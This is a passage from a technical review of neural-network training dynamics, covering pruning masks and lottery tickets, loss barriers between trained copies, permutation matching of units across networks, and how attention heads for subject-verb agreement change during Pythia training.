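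A pruning mask can differ between runs even if the neurons still detect the same features. A neuron may have hundreds of incoming weights, many of which may be close to the cut-off, and a slightly different run can push some of those above it and others below it.

### Searching for the whole mask at once

Frankle and colleagues left open whether their results came from the scores or from some deeper obstacle to pruning before training. More recent work suggests that the scores are the problem. SNIP scores each weight as if all the others will stay, but weights interact. Suppose two weights add 3 and −3 to the same output. Deleting either one changes the output a lot, so both look important, yet deleting both changes nothing. Arora and Teuscher show that this matters in practice. SNIP is meant to leave the loss unchanged, but on an untrained VGG-16 its masks often changed the loss more than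 masks from a trained network did, even though those masks were not chosen for that purpose.

Their alternative, Concrete Ticket Search, selects all the weights to keep together. It freezes the network's weights and gives each the same initial probability of being kept. At each step it uses these probabilities to draw a mask, whose values can fall between 0 and 1 so that gradients can pass through. It then adjusts the probabilities to bring the masked network's outputs closer to the full network's, while lowering the average probability to the desired share of weights kept. Finally, it keeps the weights with the highest probabilities and trains them.

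The main version starts from an early checkpoint, but Arora and Teuscher also ran a version directly on the random starting weights, choosing the mask that gave the lowest loss on the task itself. Shuffling these masks or redrawing the weights lowered accuracy on both ResNet-20 and VGG-16, especially under heavy pruning. So the starting weights contain information about which particular weights are worth keeping, and this information can be extracted before training.

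The next table compares methods on ResNet-20 with 1.44% of the weights left. The compute listed covers both finding the mask and training the masked network. Gem-Miner is an earlier method that also searches for a whole mask on the starting weights.

| Method | Weights taken from | Cost in epochs | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative magnitude pruning | epoch 7.5 | 3,058 | 80.9% |
| Concrete Ticket Search | epoch 7.5 | 320 | 80.3% |
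| Concrete Ticket Search, quick version | epoch 7.5 | 180 | 79.0% |
| Gem-Miner | step zero | 320 | 77.9% |
| SynFlow | step zero | 161 | 70.2% |
| SNIP | step zero | 160 | 67.7% |
| GraSP | step zero | 160 | 62.6% |

The first three methods benefited from some early training, so the search alone does not explain their lead over the last three. Gem-Miner is the fairer comparison for SNIP because both start from the same point in training. Gem-Miner did ten percentage points better, although its developers tuned their training settings extensively.

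These searches take a lot of compute for a forecast. The standard version takes 160 epochs to find the mask, as long as the training run itself, and the quick version takes 20. A search also only finds a subnetwork that can learn the task, and ordinary training of the full network might rely on other weights.

### The same ticket with its features in different neurons

Testing whether a ticket predicts which neuron learns what requires a network whose features are known. Bebchuk and Shavit built one for this purpose. Its inputs are on or off, and some groups of four inputs form clauses. The correct answer is "yes" if all four inputs of at least one clause are on. A neuron can contribute to a "yes" by giving all four inputs of a clause positive weights. A neuron with a negative outgoing weight instead learns one positive and three negative weights. Bebchuk and Shavit call these sign patterns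 codes, and they can check every neuron-clause pair for one.

They could therefore check how close each pair had been to its final code before training. In a network with 32 hidden neurons, 59% of the pairs that ended up with a code had started with at most one wrong sign. Among all pairs, only 39% had started that close to any suitable code. By Bayes' rule, a pair that started close was at least about 2.3 times as likely to end up with a code as one that did not. Starting close gave a modest advantage, but many pairs that did so still ended up without a code. This happened more often in neurons where several clauses had started close, so a forecast must also account for what else a neuron might learn.

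Bebchuk and Shavit then made tickets from this network. They trained it, used the result to choose half of the weights in each neuron to keep, reset those to their starting values and trained again. Accuracy was 76.7%, compared with 77.1% for the full network and 73.6% for a random mask of the same size. But only 53% of the full network's codes reappeared in the same neuron, compared with 20% for a random mask. Resetting the weights to their values at epoch 10 instead of their starting values raised the share only to 54%.

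This result counts against using tickets to locate a function. The ticket had the same starting weights as the full network and a mask based on the full network's whole training run, yet almost half of the codes did not reappear in the same neurons. Many of these moved to other neurons. In one run, four codes would have ended up in one neuron, but training moved one of them to a less crowded neuron. Bebchuk and Shavit conclude that a ticket preserves a family of features but does not determine which neurons will carry them.

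They also tried forecasting, by ranking the pairs by how close they were to a code at step zero or at a checkpoint from the first 20 epochs, then building a mask from the ranking. These masks usually gave higher accuracy and more codes than SNIP, GraSP or SynFlow. They were only slightly more accurate than masks based on weight magnitudes at the same checkpoint, but they recovered substantially more codes. However, the ranking rules require knowing the clauses in advance, and the researchers counted the codes in the final network without checking whether they had formed in the neurons that the ranking favoured. The choice of rule mattered less in wider networks. With 256 hidden neurons, every rule they tried gave nearly perfect accuracy, because there were enough neurons for many arrangements of the features to work.

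## How early in training the outcome is settled

Changing the data order changes which weights survive pruning even when the starting weights stay the same, and larger networks yield winning tickets only from an early checkpoint. Both results suggest that chance still shapes the outcome early in training. To find out when its influence fades, researchers copy a partly trained network, finish training the copies separately and compare them. For most of the image classifiers they tested, copies made after the first 1.5% to 20% of training no longer reached clearly separate solutions. At the very start of training, slightly changing one weight can be enough to separate the copies.

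### The copying experiment

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, introduced the experiment:

1. Train a network for t steps.
2. Make two copies of it.
3. Train each copy to the end with its own data order and its own random alterations to the images.
4. Measure the loss barrier between the two trained copies.

If A and B are the two lists of trained weights, any weighted average of them is another list of weights for the same architecture, and one can measure its loss L. The barrier is the largest rise in loss along the line from one network to the other:

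barrier = maximum over α of [L(αA + (1 − α)B) − αL(A) − (1 − α)L(B)], for α between 0 and 1

Two networks are linearly mode connected if the barrier between them is about zero.

A small network shows how a barrier can arise. Two ReLU neurons with outgoing weights of 1 and incoming weights of 1 and −1 together compute the absolute value of x. One neuron passes on positive inputs, and the other turns negative inputs positive. Suppose two runs learn this function with the neurons' roles swapped. The examples are x = 1 and x = −1, both with target 1, and the loss is half the squared error.

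| Share of run A (α) | Neuron 1's incoming weight | Neuron 2's incoming weight | Output for either example | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 0 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Both trained networks are perfect, but halfway between them the incoming weights cancel and the output is zero. The barrier is 0.5.

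Frankle and colleagues measured the barrier in classification error instead of loss, using 30 points along the line. They called a network stable if the barrier was below 2%. The experiment is still a standard reference, and *Model Merging* (2026), a text on combining trained networks, uses it to explain the loss barrier.

### When the copies stop separating

LeNet, a small digit classifier, was stable from its random starting weights. The other networks became stable only later in training. When their copies separated at step zero, a network with weights halfway between those of the copies did no better than random guessing.

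| Network | Images | Stable from | Share of training completed | Test error then | Final test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST (digits) | step 0 | 0% | (untrained) | 2% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | step 1,000 | 1.5% | 20% | 6.3% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | step 2,000 | 3% | 25% | 8.3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | epoch 28 | 16% | 33% | 22% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | epoch 18 | 20% | 55% | 24% |

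These figures are for test images. On the training images, ResNet-50 became stable later, and Inception-v3 did not become stable at any checkpoint tested.

Copies made later have fewer training steps left to drift apart, which could produce the same pattern. To rule this out, Frankle and colleagues copied ResNet-20 and VGG-16, restarted the learning-rate schedule, and trained the copies for the full number of steps. The barriers were indistinguishable from those in the original experiment.

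The experiment also helps explain when lottery tickets work. Heavily pruned subnetworks matched the full network's accuracy only when they were stable, and in the larger networks stability and matching accuracy appeared at about the same early checkpoint. The subnetworks often became stable sooner than the full network. In ResNet-50, the subnetworks became stable at epoch 5 and the full network at epoch 18.

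Stable copies are still far from identical. When ResNet-20 was copied at step 2,000, the distance between the two final sets of weights was more than half the distance the weights cover in a whole training run. The two copies also classified about the same number of test images differently whether or not the full network was stable. The region of low loss that the network ends up in is settled early, but many details within it remain open.

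### Disturbing one copy once

In the original experiment, new noise enters at every step after the copies split, so the experiment can't show how much noise is needed to make them diverge. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, removed that noise. They trained both copies on the same batches with the same image alterations and deterministic arithmetic, and confirmed that undisturbed copies finished identical. They then disturbed one copy at a single step, t, and trained both to the end.

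Their main network was a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 for 25,000 steps. They measured the size of each disturbance as a fraction of the overall size of the starting weights. Each disturbance's direction came from either the gradient on one extra batch or random noise.

| When they disturbed the copy | Result |
|---|---|
| step 0 | a disturbance of 0.01% reliably produced a large barrier |
| about step 125 (0.5% of training) | the same disturbances produced much smaller barriers |
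| halfway through training | only very large disturbances, of 10%, produced a barrier |

At step zero, changing a single weight out of roughly a million by about 0.01% of a typical starting weight was still enough to produce a barrier. That change is well below the rounding differences that ordinary graphics processors introduce. The direction of the disturbance made little difference at this stage, but later in training, disturbances along a gradient did more damage than random ones.

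A single disturbance has less effect than the constant noise of ordinary training. Kwok and colleagues confirmed this by repeating the original version of the experiment, in which the barriers were at least as high as with a single disturbance. So the sharp improvement by step 125 doesn't mean that an ordinary run has settled by then.

They also changed the training recipe to see what makes a network less sensitive:

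- Raising the learning rate gradually over the first 20% of training, instead of the first 2%, lowered the barriers.
- A network with 8 layers instead of 20, but wider and with a similar number of weights, was the most stable of the single changes they tried. Because width and depth changed together, the experiment can't show which of them helped.
- Combining the two changes helped more than either alone, but disturbances at step zero still produced barriers.
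- Adam made training less stable than SGD.

Their results for batch size and weight decay are unclear, since the paper's main text and appendix give opposite directions for both.

### Starting from a trained network

Fine-tuning continues training an already trained model on a new task, so it starts from weights that are no longer random. Kwok and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on the 100 image classes of CIFAR-100, then fine-tuned it on the 10 classes of CIFAR-10. When they fine-tuned from a late checkpoint, disturbances of up to 1% gave barriers of 0.00. In the opposite direction, from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, the barriers were at most 0.01.

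The copies still moved apart. For disturbances near the start of fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, the final distance between the copies was 39.4 with a 0.001% disturbance and 40.4 with a 1% disturbance. Making the disturbance a thousand times larger increased the distance by less than 3%. Neither disturbance produced a barrier.

Longer pretraining did not always reduce barriers in language models. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, from checkpoints at 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps. On two of the five tasks, the last checkpoint gave the largest barriers. Later checkpoints of OLMo, a model with a billion weights, also gave larger barriers after fine-tuning on math word problems. So we can't assume a well-trained language model will reach the same region of low loss each time someone fine-tunes it.

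### A barrier does not show that units swapped roles

In the two-neuron example, the barrier came entirely from a swap, but a barrier can also arise between networks that have only one neuron. If the neuron's output is a·tanh(wx), the weights a = w = 1 and a = w = −1 give the same function, because tanh(−x) = −tanh(x). Halfway between them, both weights are zero, so the output is zero and there is a barrier, even though the neuron does the same job in both networks. A barrier can also separate two networks that have learned different functions.

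Kwok and colleagues looked for swaps with permutation matching, which reorders one copy's units to line them up as closely as possible with the other's. Reordering would remove the barrier completely in the two-neuron example. In their ResNets, the matching reordered some units, with a weak tendency to reorder more when the barrier was higher, but undoing these apparent swaps did not lower the barriers at all.

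They conclude that the copies probably compute different things. As evidence, the outputs of the last block of layers were less similar in copies with higher barriers between them. They can't rule out that a better matching method would find an ordering that lowers the barrier. Their result also doesn't show that each unit kept its role, since units can change roles in a network that also changes in other ways. Checking this would require identifying what each unit does in both copies.

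The absence of a barrier is also limited evidence that two copies of a network implement a behaviour in the same heads. Suppose the behaviour affects 1% of the test examples and the copies implement it in different heads. Even if the network halfway between them loses the behaviour completely, the error rises by at most one percentage point, so the pair still counts as connected under the 2% threshold. A rare behaviour could therefore end up in different heads even when the copies separated after the network as a whole had become stable.

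### What sensitivity means for a forecast

Although the starting weights fix the outcome of deterministic training, a forecasting rule usually reduces them to a summary, such as each unit's overlap with a feature, and picks the unit with the highest value. If two copies of a network differ by only 0.01% in one starting weight, their summaries are almost the same, so the rule picks the same unit for both unless two units are nearly tied. If different units then learn the behaviour in the two copies, that pick is wrong for at least one of them.

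We can't tell from the barriers how often that happens. A unit with a large head start might learn the behaviour in both copies even if many other weights end up different. In Ding and colleagues' modular-addition experiments, a frequency's starting signal predicted its survival well despite disturbances far larger than a change to one weight. When several units start out almost equal, a small disturbance is more likely to determine which one learns the behaviour.

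One could measure this by disturbing the same starting weights 100 times, training the network each time, and recording which unit learns the behaviour. As with the 30 pruned networks of Hayou and colleagues, the share of runs with the most common outcome would be the maximum accuracy of any rule that can't detect the disturbance. Repeating this for many sets of starting weights would show how large a unit's initial advantage must be for a prediction to be reliable.

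Noise affects a forecast less when it is made from a later checkpoint. Frankle and colleagues' ResNet-20 reached connected solutions from step 2,000 regardless of data order, so units with a large effect on its output probably kept their roles from then on. Those roles may still be hard to recognise at that point, because the weights are closer to their starting values than to their final ones. Pruning has the same difficulty, since a good mask exists long before it can be identified from the sizes of the weights.

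### An accidental test in language-model pretraining

The language-model experiments above cover only fine-tuning. For pretraining, the three "weight-seed" runs of Pythia-160M are close to a copying experiment. Despite their label, these runs did not start from new weights.

Tang and colleagues found the mislabelling by comparing the runs' early checkpoints with the original model's. At step 0, the runs' random weights differ from the original model's by about as much as two independent draws should. The learning rate is zero in the first step, so the weights should not change between step 0 and step 1. But at step 1 they exactly match the original model's, which suggests that something reset them.

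To check that training continued from the reset weights, Tang and colleagues used spare rows of the embedding, which belong to no token in the training data. Training only shrinks these rows, so they keep the direction they had when the run began. In the finished models, they still point almost exactly the way they did at step 1. Tang and colleagues also confirmed that the data was in its original order by looking at which tokens had not yet appeared by each run's early checkpoints.

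However, the runs were not exact repeats. Adam keeps running averages of past gradients, and in these runs the averages still included the first gradient, computed on the discarded weights. The first change to the weights therefore pointed in a different direction from the original's, with a cosine similarity of 0.67, where 1 means the same direction. Tang and colleagues confirmed this explanation on one group of parameters for which they could calculate the expected update, which matched the actual update with a similarity of 0.997 in all three runs.

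The weight-seed runs therefore resemble Kwok and colleagues' disturbed copies, with the same weights and data but a different push at the start. This may help explain why the runs ended up so far from the original. Numerical noise may also have contributed. Tang and colleagues retrained the original model with the same starting weights, data order and software version, but on 8 graphics processors instead of 32. Preferences passed between the rerun and the original only about as strongly as between models with different data orders.

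The distance between the weight-seed runs and the original does not show whether a barrier separates them. The stable ResNet-20 copies were far apart, and distance had little or no relation to barrier height in Kwok and colleagues' fine-tuned BERT models. It remains to be tested whether the same heads do the same jobs in the weight-seed runs as in the original.

### Studies that relied on the labels

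The mislabelling undermines any conclusion about starting weights that relies on the released weight-seed runs. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) examined which kinds of text move a model towards its final weights at each stage of training. The pattern was highly consistent across the weight-seed runs and varied somewhat more across the runs with a new data order, so the paper suggests that data order may matter more than starting weights. But the weight-seed runs had the same starting weights and the same data order, so they would be expected to look alike, and the comparison can't show which factor matters more. The paper's broader finding, that the pattern is similar across most ordinary seeds, does not depend on these runs.

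The weights differ at step 0, so comparing them there would not have revealed the problem. Anyone using these models also needs to check step 1. Tang and colleagues found a second mismatch. The runs labelled "data-seed" share the original's starting weights, but their data orders don't match those of the ordinary runs with the same seed number. Comparing data-seed 1 with ordinary seed 1, for example, doesn't isolate the effect of starting weights, because the data order differs too. The data-seed runs can still be used for the induction-head test that keeps every starting weight fixed.

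Studies that use only the ordinary seeds avoid the problem but still can't separate the two factors. For example, *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) follows social biases through ten runs of the 410-million-weight model.

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) varied the two seeds separately, using five for the starting weights and three for the data order. Neither seed affected accuracy on inputs like those in training, but changing either one often shifted accuracy on unfamiliar inputs by at least 10%, and in extreme cases by more than 90%. The spread was about the same for both. This suggests that a forecast based only on the starting weights would miss the similarly large effect of data order, at least for how a whole network behaves on unfamiliar inputs.

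## Matching the units of separately trained networks

Two networks trained from different starting weights often reach almost the same accuracy. They may have learned the same functions in different units, or different functions that work equally well. In the first case, someone who knows what each unit does in one network could look for its counterpart in the other, but in the second case some units have no counterpart. Researchers try to tell the two cases apart with permutation matching, which reorders the units of one network to line them up with similar units in the other. Reordering did not lower the barriers between the copies that Kwok and colleagues disturbed, but it has sometimes completely removed the barrier between networks that share no starting weights.

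### Pairing units as an assignment problem

Activation matching pairs units that respond alike. It runs the same inputs through networks A and B, records every unit's outputs, and computes a similarity for each pair of units in the same layer. Suppose each network has a layer of three neurons with these similarities, where 1 means that two neurons' outputs always rise and fall in proportion:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
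|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| A2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| A3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

A matching gives each neuron in A a different partner in B, and the best matching has the highest total similarity. Of the six possible matchings, the best pairs A1 with B2, A2 with B1 and A3 with B3, for a total of 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.6 = 2.2. The neurons of B should therefore go in the order B2, B1, B3. Repeatedly choosing the most similar remaining pair would match A1 with B1, then A3 with B3, then A2 with B2, for a lower total of 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.3 = 1.8.

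A layer of 512 neurons has about 10¹¹⁶⁶ orderings, far too many to try. But finding the best matching is a linear assignment problem, which the Hungarian algorithm solves quickly. The algorithm gives every neuron a partner, even one that has no real counterpart. It pairs A3 with B3, for example, although they are only moderately alike, so a pairing alone is not evidence that two neurons do the same job.

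Weight matching compares the weights instead and needs no data. For networks with one hidden layer and no biases, the similarity of neuron i in A and neuron j in B is

S(i, j) = wᵢ·w′ⱼ + aᵢ·a′ⱼ

where w and a are the incoming and outgoing weights in A, and w′ and a′ are those in B. The matching with the highest total also brings the two networks' weights as close together as reordering can.

In a deeper network, the best matching for one layer depends on the matchings for the others. A neuron's incoming weights are listed in the order of the previous layer's neurons, so reordering that layer changes the similarities in this one. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) prove in *Git Re-Basin* that finding the best matching is NP-hard with two or more hidden layers, so no known method is fast in every case. Their approximate method solves the assignment problem for one layer while holding the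 others fixed, then moves to another layer, and repeats until nothing improves. It takes seconds to a few minutes but may miss the best matching.

### Entezari's conjecture and the effect of width

In 2021, Rahim Entezari and colleagues conjectured that sufficiently wide networks trained separately by SGD mostly have no loss barrier between them once their units are suitably reordered. They proved this for untrained networks with random weights and one very wide hidden layer.

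Ainsworth and colleagues provided much of the early evidence for trained networks. On handwritten digits, matching removed the barrier. On CIFAR-10, it removed the barrier between much wider ResNet-20 networks, but not between those of ordinary width. *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reports that the networks had to be 32 times as wide for the barrier to reach zero. On ImageNet, matching lowered the barrier by 67%.

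In *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them*, Benzing, Schug and colleagues (2022) also found that width matters. In fully connected networks, where every neuron receives input from the whole previous layer, matching removed the barrier if the layers were wide enough. In simple convolutional networks, a noticeable barrier usually remained even when the networks were wide, and training with a high learning rate made it larger.

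Here too, a remaining barrier may only mean that the algorithm missed a better matching, because there are too many orderings to check. Ainsworth and colleagues constructed a pair of solutions that no reordering connects, but SGD did not produce them.

A zero barrier between very wide networks also doesn't by itself show that they learned the same features, because Entezari's proof covers untrained networks. One likely reason the barrier can vanish without training is that a wide layer contains so many different neurons that each has a close match in the other network.

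Zhou, Yang and colleagues averaged the weights of two matched networks. In nearly every layer, the averaged network's activity pointed in almost the same direction as the average of the two original networks' activities. The original networks' activities still differed clearly from each other, so matching makes the networks compatible layer by layer without making their units identical.

If each function had one corresponding unit in every network, matchings would also agree with each other. If unit 5 of A matches unit 9 of C, and unit 9 of C matches unit 2 of B, then unit 5 of A should match unit 2 of B when A and B are matched directly. Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, tested this by matching A and B to a third network, C, and then measuring the barrier between A and B. The barrier fell as the networks became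 wider, but it stayed well above the barrier after matching A and B directly. Direct and indirect matching paired the units quite differently, and widening the networks did not make the pairings more alike.

So a unit's counterpart in another network can depend on the method used to find it. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the matching algorithms may be at fault. Another possibility is that many units in a wide layer are nearly interchangeable, so many different matchings work about equally well.

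### Attention heads and experts

Matching two transformers takes more than reordering their units. Between layers, a transformer carries information in one long vector at each position. In many designs, one can rotate this vector's coordinates throughout the network and adjust the weights that read and write it without changing the function the network computes. Two transformers may therefore represent the same information along different directions, and their heads look unrelated until someone undoes the rotation.

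Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, estimate this rotation along with the matching of neurons and heads. Comparing a head's raw weights would be misleading, because doubling its query weights and halving its key weights changes nothing. They compare products of weights instead:

cost(i, j) = ‖QKᵢ − QK′ⱼ‖² + ‖OVᵢ − OV′ⱼ‖²

QK is the product of a head's query and key weights, which determines where the head attends. OV is the product of the weights that determine what it copies. The double bars with the exponent mean the sum of the squared entries. The heads are paired to minimize the total cost. Reordering alone often left a barrier, but with these additions Theus and colleagues found paths with little or no barrier between separately trained vision transformers and between separately trained GPT-2 language models.

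They also point out that a head can be split in two without changing what the network computes. Both new heads attend to the same positions as the original, and one supplies, say, 30% of its output and the other 70%. A job done by one head in one network could therefore be shared by two in another, and a one-to-one matching would miss one of them.

How a model encodes positions also affects matching. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) studies rotary encoding, the position-dependent rotation used in the hand-written induction circuit. The rotation sits between the query and key weights, so two heads with the same query-key product can attend differently. Heads in a layer remain interchangeable, but matching them requires a different comparison. Tran and colleagues found that whether matched transformers are connected depends strongly on the encoding.

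*On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) extends weight matching to separately trained models with several parallel experts. A low barrier concerns only the overall loss, so one would still have to test whether matched heads do a particular job, for example with the random-token test for induction.

### One reordering for the whole of training

Sharma and colleagues tested whether a pairing computed from finished networks also holds earlier in training. They trained two VGG-16 networks on CIFAR-10 with different starting weights and data orders, computed a reordering from the finished networks, and applied it to every earlier pair of checkpoints. The finished networks had an error barrier of about 70% before reordering. With the reordering, the barrier was between 3% and 8% at every point in training.

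The pairing's success at the very start of training is weak evidence, because untrained networks perform at chance and their average can hardly do worse. Success at later checkpoints is stronger evidence that units don't regularly exchange roles during training. If they did, a pairing based on their final roles should fail at checkpoints from before the exchange.

The pairing also held when the data order changed. Sharma and colleagues ran the copying experiment on both networks. From about epoch 5, copies of the same network no longer separated, and the reordering computed from the two original networks also lined up A's copies with B's, although it used no information from the copies. This is some of the best evidence that the broad division of labour among units forms early, at least in this kind of network.

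However, settling early is neither necessary nor sufficient for matching well. With a low learning rate, VGG-16 copies with the same starting weights stayed connected whatever the data order, but matching failed to connect networks with different starting weights. With a high learning rate and no weight decay, data order separated the copies from the start, but activation matching succeeded.

Sharma and colleagues then pruned both networks step by step. The reordering computed from the full networks lined up the pruned ones at each step, and did so better than a new matching computed from the pruned networks. They also reordered B to match A, reset B's weights to an early checkpoint, applied A's pruning mask and retrained B. B reached the full network's accuracy with as little as about 7% of its weights left. Without the reordering, B did not reach that accuracy with A's mask at any level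 of pruning.

### From description to forecast

A matching found after training describes what the units learned rather than predicting it, because both networks must have finished training, and by then one could examine the units directly. The matching also fits early checkpoints, but that doesn't mean anyone could have found it from those checkpoints alone.

To make a forecast, one would train network A and work out what its units do, then draw new starting weights for network B and match B's units to A's before B's training begins or soon after. Each label copied from a unit in A to its match in B would be a prediction about what that unit will do. The important question is how early one can find a matching that agrees with the matching found after B is trained.

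Weight matching works poorly early in training. In the VGG-16 experiments, it could not line up two checkpoints from the same epoch until about epoch 80 of 150, although the reordering from the end of training lined them up well. The early matchings failed even though they brought the weights closer together than the final one did, so closer weights did not mean a better reordering. Weight matching depends mostly on large weights, and the weights for a feature that a network has yet to learn may still be small. Activation matching found good reorderings sooner.

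In VGG-16, a weight matching computed at about epoch 10 aligned the trained networks about as well as the final matching did, even though it failed to align the networks as they were at epoch 10. But this result is about the barrier between the networks, whereas a forecast about units depends on the individual pairs of units.

Sharma and colleagues also counted how many units an early reordering and the final one put in the same place. Two random reorderings of a layer agree on one unit on average, whatever the layer's width. Agreement was lowest early in training and generally rose, and the layers nearest the input settled first. So a forecast from an early checkpoint should be more reliable for the first layers than for later ones, where many of the more complex functions form.

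Benzing and colleagues trained two fully connected networks on Fashion MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, and found a reordering that matched the units of one trained network to those of the other. They then used the same reordering to match the two networks' starting weights, and averaged them. The averaged network classified the pictures well above chance, although each untrained network does no better than guessing.

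Reordering neurons by their final roles helped even untrained networks, which should not have happened if those roles had nothing to do with the starting weights. The starting weights of matched neurons must therefore have had something useful in common. The effect might depend on the neurons staying close to their starting weights, since these networks were wide (2,048 neurons per layer) and trained for only five epochs. In convolutional networks, the average of the reordered starting weights did not perform notably better than chance.

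Benzing and colleagues could even find such a reordering without training. If moving from B's starting weights towards A's reordered ones is to lower the loss, that movement should point against B's gradient. They therefore looked for the reordering that minimizes

(A's reordered weights − B's weights) · (gradient of the loss at B's weights)

This is another assignment problem. Making it work required replacing the plain gradient with the step direction of a more sophisticated optimizer and adding the same term with the networks' roles exchanged. In fully connected networks, the resulting reordering worked about as well on the starting weights as the one found after training, but the method failed in convolutional networks.

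That result is a success before training, but a forecast has to hold after training. Sharma and colleagues report that in their larger networks, reorderings computed from the starting weights did not lower the barriers after training, unlike in earlier work on smaller networks. On present evidence, the starting weights of wide fully connected networks contain usable information about the final matching, but nobody has extracted such information from convolutional networks.

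### Moving a lottery ticket to new starting weights

A winning ticket's mask loses much of its value on redrawn starting weights, possibly because it no longer fits the order of the units. Adnan, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Training from Random Initialization*, tested whether reordering the mask to fit would restore the ticket:

1. Train networks A and B from different starting weights.
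2. Prune A in rounds to obtain a mask.
3. Use activation matching to reorder A's units to fit B's, and reorder the mask in the same way.
4. Reset B to an early checkpoint, or to its starting weights, apply the reordered mask and train.

For comparison, they trained B with A's mask in its original order, and A with its own mask. They removed 80% to 97% of the weights in ResNet-20 (at up to 16 times its usual width), and from 80% up to 90% or 95% in VGG-11 and ResNet-50. The table gives test accuracy with 90% of the weights removed and the rest reset to their values at epoch 25. The last column shows how much of the gap between the two comparison results the reordering closed.

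| Network and images | A with its own mask | B with the reordered mask | B with the mask as it was | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 90.8% | 89.8% | 86% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 91.4% | 90.0% | 88.8% | 45% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-100 | 65.2% | 61.3% | 59.4% | 33% |
| ResNet-20, 16 times as wide, CIFAR-100 | 82.1% | 80.6% | 79.4% | 43% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 70.7% | 66.4% | 64.8% | 27% |

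Both of B's masks keep the same number of weights in each layer, so they differ only in which weights they keep. Much of a mask's pattern therefore carries over to another network after translation into that network's order of units, but the positions of the kept weights are specific to one training run. Adnan and colleagues attribute the remaining gap from the original ticket at least partly to imperfect matching, since wider networks matched better and had smaller gaps. The gap was largest on ImageNet, where they used only a small part of the training data for the matching.

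The benefit nearly disappears when training restarts from B's random starting weights. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with 90% of the weights removed, the reordered mask reached 88.6% and the unreordered one 88.5%. The original ticket also did worse when trained from step zero, reaching 89.5%, as expected for networks of this size.

Moving the mask doesn't reproduce the original network's behaviour either. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, Adnan and colleagues trained five networks with reordered masks, each from its own starting weights. Pairs of these networks disagreed on about 11% of the test images, close to the 9% for networks pruned independently of one another. Five runs of the original ticket, which shared their starting weights and differed only in data order, disagreed on 3.5%.

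The main procedure can't forecast anything, because it trains B to the end before reordering the mask. In a further experiment, Adnan and colleagues matched a fully trained A to a B that had trained for only 5 of its 200 epochs, which is close to the forecasting design above. They used ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and reset B's weights to epoch 20:

| Weights removed | Mask as it was | Reordered by matching at epoch 5 | Reordered by matching at epoch 200 |
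|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90.1% | 90.5% | 90.7% |
| 90% | 88.8% | 89.2% | 89.5% |
| 95% | 87.3% | 87.4% | 88.3% |
| 97% | 85.4% | 85.8% | 86.1% |

The early matching gave about half or more of the final matching's benefit in three of the four rows, but almost none at 95%. The reported uncertainty in the early results is 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points, about as large as the gains, so this is only a hint that the correspondence is already visible at epoch 5. Accuracy also measures the correspondence only indirectly. Comparing the epoch-5 pairs with the final pairs, unit by unit, would show how many of A's labels would have been assigned to the right units in B.

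## Heads and experts followed through language-model training

Matching two image classifiers after five epochs gave only a hint of which units would correspond at the end of training. Language models allow a more direct check, because several developers have published checkpoints from throughout training. Researchers can compare the units that carry a behaviour at an early checkpoint with those that carry it in the finished model. For attention heads, the two lists often differ, because the behaviour appears within the first few percent of training but the heads that carry it keep changing afterwards. The neurons that carry a behaviour change less, and in models with experts, the choice of expert for each token becomes stable fairly early.

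### The heads behind subject-verb agreement

A language model should continue "The key to the cabinet" with "is" and "The keys to the cabinet" with "are". To do so, it uses attention heads to carry the subject's number (singular or plural) past the second noun to the last position. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) followed this behaviour through the training of Pythia-1B (16 layers of 8 heads) and ten runs of Pythia-410M (24 layers of 16 heads).

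They measure the behaviour by the agreement gap G, the average logarithm of the right verb's probability divided by the wrong verb's. In the finished Pythia-1B, G is 3.48, or odds of about 32 to 1 for the right verb. They then interfere with one head at the last position and see how far the gap moves:

necessity = (G − G after averaging) / G

sufficiency = (G − G after swapping) / (G − G on the other sentence)

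The necessity test replaces the head's output with its average over many sentences, which removes any information specific to this subject. The sufficiency test replaces it with the head's output on the matching sentence whose subject has the other grammatical number, so a sentence containing "key" gets the output for "keys". If the head carries all the information about the subject's number, this swap shifts the gap as much as changing the sentence itself would.

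Take head 7 of layer 13 in the finished model. Averaging its output lowers the gap from 3.48 to 1.15, so its necessity is 67%. Swapping its output turns the gap to −1.25, and the other sentence alone gives −3.48, so its sufficiency is 4.73/6.96, or 68%. Yao and colleagues score each head by the lower of its two results. The table follows the three heads that mattered most in Pythia-1B:

| Training step | Layer 15, head 7 | Layer 15, head 2 | Layer 13, head 7 |
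|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 43% | 48% | under 2% |
| 2,000 | 49% | 31% | under 4% |
| 5,000 | 51% | 24% | 12% |
| 8,000 | 43% | 18% | 22% |
| 18,000 | 25% | 15% | 41% |
| 50,000 | 9% | 14% | 55% |
| 143,000 (end) | 4% | 14% | 67% |

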